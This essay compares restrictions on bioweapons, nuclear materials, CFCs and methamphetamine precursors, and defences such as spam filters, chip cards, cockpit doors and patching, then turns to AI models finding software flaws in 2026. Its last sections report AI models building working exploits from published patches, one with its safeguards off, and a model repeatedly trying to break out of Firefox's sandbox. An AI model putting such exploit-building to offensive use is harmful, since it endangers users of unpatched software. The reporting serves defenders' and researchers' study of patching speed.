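Governments restricted dangerous materials long before AI, and four of these restrictions are documented well enough to judge: bans on biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, limits on who may have nuclear weapons, and US controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine. In each case, the outcome depended on who could evade the rule, how evasion would be detected, and what the evaders did next. It is harder to establish what would have happened without the restrictions, and only the methamphetamine case comes close to an experiment.

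### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that no global agency inspects laboratories or enforces the ban. A state that wanted to cheat needed little more than microbiologists, fermentation tanks and secrecy. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today, a trade magazine.

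Some of the best evidence came from an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax killed nearly 70 people in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) settled the matter by working out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The line matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

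Meselson's team could not investigate on the spot until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and published its proof 15 years after the deaths. A former deputy chief of the Soviet programme told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He thought that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The death toll is only his estimate, but his account of the filter is consistent with the map. If the workers had replaced the filter, there would have been no outbreak for outsiders to investigate.

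The treaty may have prevented some programmes, but without inspections nobody can tell how many. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty doesn't explain that decision. The treaty clearly failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme after signing. Of the four cases, this one best fits the complaint that rules bind only those who comply.

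### Nuclear weapons: a scarce material and a high price

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons and offers them help with nuclear power in return. The five members that already had the weapons are exempt from the ban.

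Much of the enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation works through suppliers. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Its members sell to countries that want electricity and refuse those that want weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries can enrich it or extract plutonium on an industrial scale. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, and that intelligence agencies have only a few nuclear states to watch. The United States pursues agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves.

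Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the nuclear material countries declare stays in civilian use, but they can miss what a country doesn't declare. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the extent of the work came out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Enrichment is also hard to restrict to civilian use. The centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can keep running until the uranium is fit for a bomb, which is why Iran's centrifuges caused such a long dispute. Klyman and Piliero's phrase "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses is therefore too strong for enrichment.

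Non-proliferation has not stopped every state from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined, left, and tested a weapon in 2006. Attempts to stop other states have sometimes led to war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow. Anyone who proposes non-proliferation as a model for AI should take these failures and wars into account.

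It is also unclear how much of the restraint the treaty produced. Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but they had American protection, and many governments never wanted the expense. The treaty probably helped by giving each country some assurance that its neighbours weren't building a bomb either.

### CFCs: cheating that showed up in the air

Much better measurements exist for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they destroy the ozone layer. These gases were once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Since 2010 the treaty has banned their production worldwide for uses that release them into the air. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

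Governments report their own production, but scientists don't have to take their word for it. Two networks measure CFCs at 13 remote sites around the world. Since scientists also know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys each gas, they can work out how much people are releasing:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

For CFC-11, used to make foam, the amount in the air should have fallen faster after 2010. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. Someone was apparently making the gas again, and scientists announced the problem publicly in 2018. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the networks, gives these estimates:

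| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The ranges for the world totals overlap, but scientists know the changes more precisely than the totals. They estimate the fall between 2018 and 2019 at 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000.

When polluted air reached two monitoring stations in East Asia, researchers used wind records to trace it mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a usual by-product of making it had risen and fallen in a similar way, which pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because much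 of the world has no station downwind.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, got 18 companies in ten provinces to confirm that they used CFC-11 despite the ban. Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* reports that CFC-11 was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" when inspectors came, and CFC-11 producers moved often to avoid them. According to Global Insulation, the campaigners suspected that the legal chemical had become scarce and that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized firms had switched back to CFC-11 as a result.

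The Chinese government then cracked down, and by 2019 emissions were back to their earlier level. The publicity may not deserve all the credit, because the related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017 and 2018, and the first public report appeared only in May 2018. China's improvement has lasted for at least one of those chemicals, CFC-12. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country's emissions fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. It also finds that about three-quarters of the world's remaining CFC-12 emissions have not been traced to a country.

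The cheating did little damage because it was brief. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the cheating released 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of the gas by 2019 and will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. Some of the illegal gas is still inside new foam and will leak out slowly, so the final figure is uncertain.

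A legal exemption in the Montreal Protocol may do more harm than the cheating did. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its experts expected only 0.5% to escape and expected such use to decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% usually escapes, and find that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If losses continue at that rate, the ozone layer at middle latitudes will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066. The two estimates of delay use somewhat different measures, but these seven years are much longer than the one-year delay from the cheating.

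Without the treaty, many firms would presumably have kept using CFCs, since some Chinese foam makers still preferred CFC-11 decades later for its price and quality. Funding has helped keep poorer countries in the treaty. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, but they failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

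### Methamphetamine: a chokepoint that held for months

In 1995, American drug agents had what looks like an ideal target in the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Drug makers needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines, and couldn't easily produce their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* explains that only a handful of companies in the world made these chemicals in bulk, because production takes expensive equipment and exact technique. A 1993 law had extended record-keeping requirements to products containing only ephedrine and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a supplier's registration without proving criminal intent.

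In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that together provided more than half of the ingredients used for methamphetamine nationally. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
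| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | The same |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | The same |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | The same |

Among people arrested for any crime in three Californian cities, use of the drug fell by 55%. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. Price was a poor guide to the shortage. Judged by price alone, the effect would have seemed over by the autumn, but hospital admissions and arrests followed purity more closely.

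The supply shutdown was large and sudden, which makes it easier to separate its effects from other trends. Methamphetamine use had been rising before the raid, so when it returned to its old level after 18 months, it may still have been lower than it would have been without the raid. Even so, the DEA had removed half the national supply of an essential ingredient, and the market replaced it in less than two years.

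Methamphetamine makers found several ways round the rules. Some bought pseudoephedrine tablets, whose manufacturers didn't have to keep records of their customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*, one family that ran three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of the tablets to methamphetamine dealers in less than a year. When Congress regulated them too, traffickers got supplies through Canada, and after Canada tightened its rules in 2003 they moved production to Mexico. An earlier control had cut off the ingredient that motorcycle gangs used and pushed underground chemists towards ephedrine, which yields a more potent form of the drug.

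Later state limits on cold medicines had a narrower success. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. That meant fewer fires and fewer children breathing toxic fumes. But Mexican traffickers already supplied most of the drug, and police reported that the traffickers quickly took over the small laboratories' customers.

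### Why some restrictions lasted

The nuclear and methamphetamine restrictions were possible because there were few suppliers, but the 1995 raid shows that controlling those suppliers may only work temporarily on its own. The nuclear and ozone treaties also had ways to detect violations, and they offered benefits to those who complied. The nuclear treaty offered reactor fuel, and the ozone treaty offered replacement chemicals and money. The ban on biological weapons had no comparable way to detect violations.

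A restriction is easier to maintain when honest users have an alternative and evaders don't. Most manufacturers could give up CFCs because other chemicals did the same job with less damage to the ozone layer. When one of these apparently ran short in China, firms went back to CFC-11. Restrictions on methamphetamine were harder to maintain because producers had another way to make the drug.

The CFC-11 case also supports Bostrom's point that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work despite some cheating. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the public warning, yet the ozone layer will recover only slightly late. Cheating on an anthrax ban would be more dangerous, because a secret stock could do most of its damage in a day.

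The same features can be checked for the three things a government might try to restrict in AI:

| Feature | Advanced chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few suppliers | Yes | At the frontier only | No |
| Outsiders can see violations | Large data centres, perhaps | Publication, but not private copying | Rarely |
| Honest users have a substitute | Rented computing, for many uses | Hosted models, for many uses | Older methods, at higher cost |
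| Evaders need fresh supplies | Yes, to keep up | Only to get better models | Only to get better methods |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because chips are reportedly smuggled to China on a large scale, Chinese firms could eventually make comparable ones, and better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful that governments can use chips to control who builds the most advanced models. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up.

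Smuggling also undermines chip controls less than nuclear controls. AI Frontiers observes that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Enough smuggled plutonium for one bomb defeats the purpose of non-proliferation, but a smuggled crate of chips adds only a little to what a developer can train, just as one illegal tonne of CFC-11 adds little to ozone loss. Chip controls can therefore do some good even if smugglers regularly get past them.

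Detection is a bigger problem. Gas from a foam factory can drift to a measuring station in South Korea, but smuggled chips give off nothing that identifies them. A very large data centre would be hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling, while a small one could look like an ordinary business. Chips that report their location, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be the closest equivalent to air sampling, provided smugglers couldn't switch the reporting off.

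Restricting model weights is harder, partly because they don't get used up. Foam makers need more CFC-11 for every batch and drug users need more methamphetamine, so a shortage affects both quickly. If every developer stopped publishing models tomorrow, attackers could keep using the ones they had already downloaded and would miss only later improvements. A government would notice a forbidden release immediately but couldn't recall the copies already made, whereas the CFC-11 ban could still be enforced after a violation went unnoticed for five years.

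A safe substitute for a capable model is also hard to design. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists make new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin, and it has no separate "mode" for each use. Developers can try to remove a model's knowledge of virology because it is a fairly distinct body of knowledge. It is much less clear how they could remove the ability to attack software from a model that is good at repairing it.

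Restricting algorithms looks most like restricting biological weapons. A few people in an ordinary office can find a more efficient way to train a model, and an inspector outside would see nothing unusual. A ban on publishing such methods would restrain laboratories that publish openly, but governments might learn of secret work only from a defector, or when somebody released a model better than their known hardware should have allowed.

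Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on conduct than try to restrict the technology. They cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limits dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet (later Russian) ships without limiting the ships themselves, and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such agreements don't become obsolete each time the technology improves, but they bind only governments, not criminals.

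## Where have defences worked, and where have they failed?

Spam filters, chips in payment cards, reinforced cockpit doors and a Windows update that blocked the WannaCry attack of 2017 could all stop attackers who ignored the law. But each needed the cooperation of an organisation such as an email company, a shop, an airline or a hospital, and much of the trouble came from a lack of that cooperation.

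### Spam: a law and a filter

The United States tried a law and a technology against spam at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison. The CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, left unsolicited advertising legal but required senders to identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address and let people opt out.

Reputable firms mostly obeyed the US CAN-SPAM Act. The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) found that 89% of 100 leading online retailers honoured opt-out requests. Spammers mostly ignored the law. The spam-filter vendor MX Logic sampled 10,000 unsolicited commercial emails a week during 2004, and 97% of those emails broke the law, according to the magazine Government Technology. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that compliance never reached 1% in 2006.

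MX Logic sold filters, which gave it a reason to judge the law harshly, but an academic study was also negative. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) compared about 2.07 million spam emails from before and after the law and found no observable effect on the amount of spam, including spam sent from within the United States. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) used a larger sample and found that there tended to be less spam in the month after more trials and convictions. Fines had no such association, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. This is only a correlation, but it fits Becker's evidence that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the penalty. Convictions were rare, though, as the FTC counted just over 50 cases of any kind in nearly two years.

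Spam filters did better, and they didn't depend on arresting spammers. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted new email addresses on the web and found that two free email services blocked 86% and 95% of the spam sent to those addresses. AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, although MX Logic saw the total volume of spam rise that year.

Spammers could respond by sending more:

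spam delivered = spam sent × (1 − share blocked)

If a filter blocks 95% of spam, a spammer must send 20 messages to deliver one. Spammers could afford to do this because they sent most of their mail from other people's hijacked computers and paid very little for each message. Filters therefore protected inboxes but did not end spam, which still made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*.

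Filters also had drawbacks. Businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004, and one software firm estimated that American filters wrongly caught 3.3% of legitimate mail in early 2005 and 1.4% a few months later. Meanwhile, some spammers turned from advertising to theft. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but email providers also told the FTC that spam was becoming more malicious.

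### Cutting off the spammers' money

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something that spammers couldn't easily replace. For *Click Trajectories*, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They worked out who provided the websites, then bought pills, software and fake watches from the sites to see where the money went.

| What the spammer needs | Supply in 2010 | Replacing it |
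| --- | --- | --- |
| A web address | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 |
| A web server | Thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month from a host that ignores complaints |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of spam-advertised goods | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

When a customer pays by card, the money passes through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. Visa's contracts let it fine or expel a bank for serving illegal sellers. From late 2011, companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting used these contracts systematically. An investigator would buy something from a site advertised by spam and trace the account that took the payment. The company then complained to Visa, which told the bank to act.

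McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales operations through this campaign and had data on about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then checked what happened to their next purchase from the same seller:

| Next purchase | Account closed without a complaint | Account closed after a complaint |
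| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, but it averages two very different campaigns. For counterfeit software, 38% of purchases failed after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. For pharmacies, the failure rate was lower after a complaint, at 13% compared with 18%. These percentages rest on only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts, but what the sellers wrote supports them. A large software company had pursued every seller and then each new account the seller opened, so banks had little reason to take these sellers on. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," referring to the networks that sold the counterfeit software.

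The pharmacy campaign was less thorough, but it still cost the sellers money. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months in case customers wanted refunds, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

This was the gatekeeper strategy that Kraakman described, enforced in weeks through a private contract rather than through a trial. It worked against sellers who ignored the law, because their customers wanted to pay by Visa and their banks stood to lose far more from expulsion than they earned in fees. Customers were also reluctant to follow a seller to another form of payment. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied leaked records from a service that attacked websites for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal and moved to Bitcoin, customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch.

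The sellers fought back. Some demanded a scan of the customer's identity card to expose investigators, but this also put off real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. Others stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint. The share of pharmacy payments carrying a false business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% in the last two months of the study. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a later talk by McCoy, describes payment firms sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

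McCoy and colleagues measured payments rather than the amount of spam, so their results show damage to a business but not how many fewer emails people received. The method would also have failed if Visa had declined to act on the complaints, or if enough banks had defied Visa.

### Chip cards and the fraud that moved

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless for the next one. American banks and shops were slow to adopt chips. Each shop needed new terminals, but the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud.

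From 1 October 2015, the card networks made shops without a chip reader bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card there. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. Before the change, a shop with an old terminal lost nothing if a thief bought a $500 television with a copied chip card. Afterwards it lost $500, and it could avoid the next such loss by buying a reader. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the share of in-person payments in which a chip card was used with a chip reader rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

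Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had finished upgrading to accept chip cards, and by 62% across all American shops. The overall fall was smaller because only about 80% of storefronts accepted chips by then. If those storefronts had started with 80% of the fraud, and fraud elsewhere had stayed level, the total would have fallen by about 70% (0.8 × 87%). It may have fallen less than that because some thieves moved to the remaining shops, or because those shops had more than their share of fraud from the beginning.

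Hayashi's figures for debit cards are less flattering. They give the fraud per $10,000 spent in person:

| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit, networks that traditionally use a PIN | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Counterfeit, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Lost or stolen card, networks that traditionally use a PIN | $1.10 | $1.60 |
| Lost or stolen card, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $1.60 | $4.50 |

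Counterfeit fraud on the Visa-type networks had fallen to $6.60 by 2017 before it rose again. Visa's figures stop in 2019 and include credit cards, so both sets could be right. Hayashi also had to estimate how spending was split between in-person and remote purchases. But she offers a plausible reason for the rebound, which is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. A thief can put stolen data on a card's stripe and break its chip, and the reader may then fall back on the stripe. The new liability also didn't apply to petrol stations until October 2020. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about $0.10 per $10,000.

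Chips don't protect online purchases, where a thief only has to type in the card number. Criminologists use the term displacement for attackers' switching to another target or method in response to a defence. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) recounts that many countries that introduced chips in the 2000s saw remote fraud rise sharply soon afterwards. The American rise was gentler. On the Visa-type networks, remote fraud on debit cards rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, and then by about $2 every two years until 2019. Hayashi suggests that American thieves had less reason to switch because they could still get away with fraud in shops. Companies also had better tools for checking online purchases by 2015 than a decade earlier.

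Some of the growth in remote fraud came from honest people moving online, rather than from displacement. Remote debit spending on these networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant fraud rate of $15 per $10,000 spent, that growth alone would have raised annual fraud from $540 million to $2.7 billion.

Displacement reduces the value of a defence but seldom cancels it:

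net benefit = harm prevented at the protected target − extra harm elsewhere

If chips prevent $100 million of fraud in shops and $40 million of it reappears online, society is still $60 million better off, before counting the cost of the chips. Online payments can be defended too. Australia and France later reduced remote fraud with measures that included stronger identity checks and software that flags suspicious payments.

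Chips in payment cards protect against counterfeiting even when the counterfeiter is willing to break the law. American shops adopted chip readers because a private rule, set by the card networks, made shops without them pay for counterfeit fraud that the chip would have prevented.

### Cockpit doors and the attacker inside

On 11 September 2001, hijackers got into the cockpits of four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. American regulators then gave airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that could withstand forced entry and gunfire. No hijacker has since taken over an American airliner by breaking through one of these doors. The doors weren't the only reason, because airports also tightened their searches and passengers became far more willing to fight a hijacker. Terrorists also changed to methods that a locked cockpit can't stop. Plots in 2006 and 2009 relied on explosives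 hidden in drink bottles and underwear.

The door's designers gave the crew outside an emergency code in case the pilots passed out. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so they also put a switch in the cockpit that overrides it for several minutes at a time. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain tried to break down the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died. Investigators concluded that the captain of a Mozambican airliner had done much the same in November 2013, killing 33.

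Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before airlines reinforced cockpit doors, but the reinforced doors took away their colleagues' best chance of stopping them. The two crashes killed 183 people, far fewer than the September 11 attacks did. The doors have probably saved more lives than were lost because of them, though nobody can be sure because nobody knows how many hijackings they prevented.

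Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, as American airlines already did. It relaxed the recommendation in 2016, and Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice in 2017. German airlines argued that the two-person rule gave more people access to the cockpit and kept the door open for longer.

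Cockpit doors worked against hijackers who ignored the law, but they depended on the people inside being trustworthy. Ransomware exploits a similar weakness, because the encryption that protects a hospital's records from thieves will also lock the hospital out if a gang holds the key.

### WannaCry: a fix that many people hadn't installed

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for spying. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the fix, and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

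The American and British governments blamed North Korea, whose hackers have little to fear from foreign police. The March update still protected computers from attacks that used the flaw. This is a clear example of a defence that works whether or not the attacker follows any rules, which makes it all the more striking that so many computers lacked the update.

England's National Health Service was among the worst hit. The attack disrupted about a third of its hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The service's technology office had warned hospitals in March and April to install the repair, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the repair was free. Some ran Windows XP, a 2001 system that Microsoft by then repaired only for customers with special contracts. Microsoft released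 an XP repair to everyone once the attack was under way.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw well before the attack, but many of its customers had not installed the fix in time. Hospitals had reasons for the delay. Updating a computer that controls a scanner means taking the scanner out of use, and sometimes only the manufacturer may change its software.

Luck limited the damage from WannaCry. It tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address, and registered it.

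Then on 27 June, 105 days after the update was released, malicious software called NotPetya exploited the same flaw. It could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to enter others on the same network, so one computer without the update could endanger those that had it.

### Whose compliance a defence needs

| Measure | Who had to adopt it | Why they did | What attackers could still use |
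| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filters | Email providers | Customers disliked spam | Greater volume, phishing |
| Cutting off payments | Card networks and banks | Pressure from brand owners; fines and threat of expulsion | New banks, disguised sales |
| Chip cards | Banks and shops | Whoever lagged paid for the fraud | Magnetic stripes, online purchases |
| Cockpit doors | Airlines | Government order | Bombs, a pilot's own access |
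| Windows update | Owners of computers | Often only advice | Computers without the update |

In every row, the claim that defence works regardless of compliance holds only for the attacker, because other people still had to adopt the defence. Airlines couldn't fly without the new doors, and shops without chip readers had to cover losses from counterfeit cards. English hospitals were only given advice, and many didn't follow it. These few cases can't prove that pressure made the difference, since a door is also easier to inspect than a hospital's software. Email providers didn't need to be ordered to act, because a good filter could win them customers. A hospital that updates its computers gets little visible reward, and part of the benefit goes to other organisations that its machines would otherwise have infected.

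The attacker's motive also limits which measures are useful. Blocking card payments hurt people selling pills. The WannaCry attackers asked for Bitcoin and collected only about $140,000 in the first months. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid still had no working way to recover their files. Most investigators concluded that its purpose was destruction, which no bank could have stopped by closing an account.

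## Can defenders fix software faster than attackers exploit it?

Owners of Windows computers had 59 days to install the update that would have protected them from WannaCry. In 2026, AI models began finding thousands of unknown software flaws and using new fixes to build working attacks within hours. Some defenders got the strongest of these models months before attackers had anything similar, so the year is an unusually direct test of how much a head start helps.

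### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to release Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders. It kept the model from the public because it judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it.

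One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Years of automated testing can evidently miss flaws that a better search method will find.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the fullest account of using Mythos Preview. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, which came out in April 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, up from a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and over 100 people contributed code to the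 effort.

Most of these flaws would not have been enough on their own for an attacker to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence. Mozilla didn't test how many of the 271 would have been useful to attackers in practice. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one way out of the sandbox and failed, because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing its bugs one at a time.

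Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now win "decisively". Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that no machine could find. If a machine can find every flaw an expert can, defenders can find them too, without months of expert work. That would be the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders have the advantage. Mozilla adds that programmers must keep their code simple enough for people to understand, which may get harder as AI writes more of it.

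The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), but only if defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla could do this because it has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself. Many open-source projects have no such staff. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of them, and in an update on 22 May Anthropic reported how far the serious flaws had got:

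| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some unchecked flaws, because certain maintainers asked to see reports straight away.)

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic also said that many of the reports were recent and that it misses patches released without an announcement. Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

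Schneier was less impressed by these results, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public ledger had not grown since its launch in May, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. Secrecy protects users while a flaw is unpatched, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how far defenders have used their head start to fix flaws.

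### From a published fix to a working attack

Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it, used to be fairly safe because working out an attack from a fix took scarce expertise. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws that already had a public patch.

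Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens the work of turning a published fix into an exploit. They gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs websites' code, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, when the Firefox release containing that fix would still have been 18 days away. Opus 4.8, a public model run with its safeguards off, built two.

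The same researchers tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic schedule for business computers typically takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

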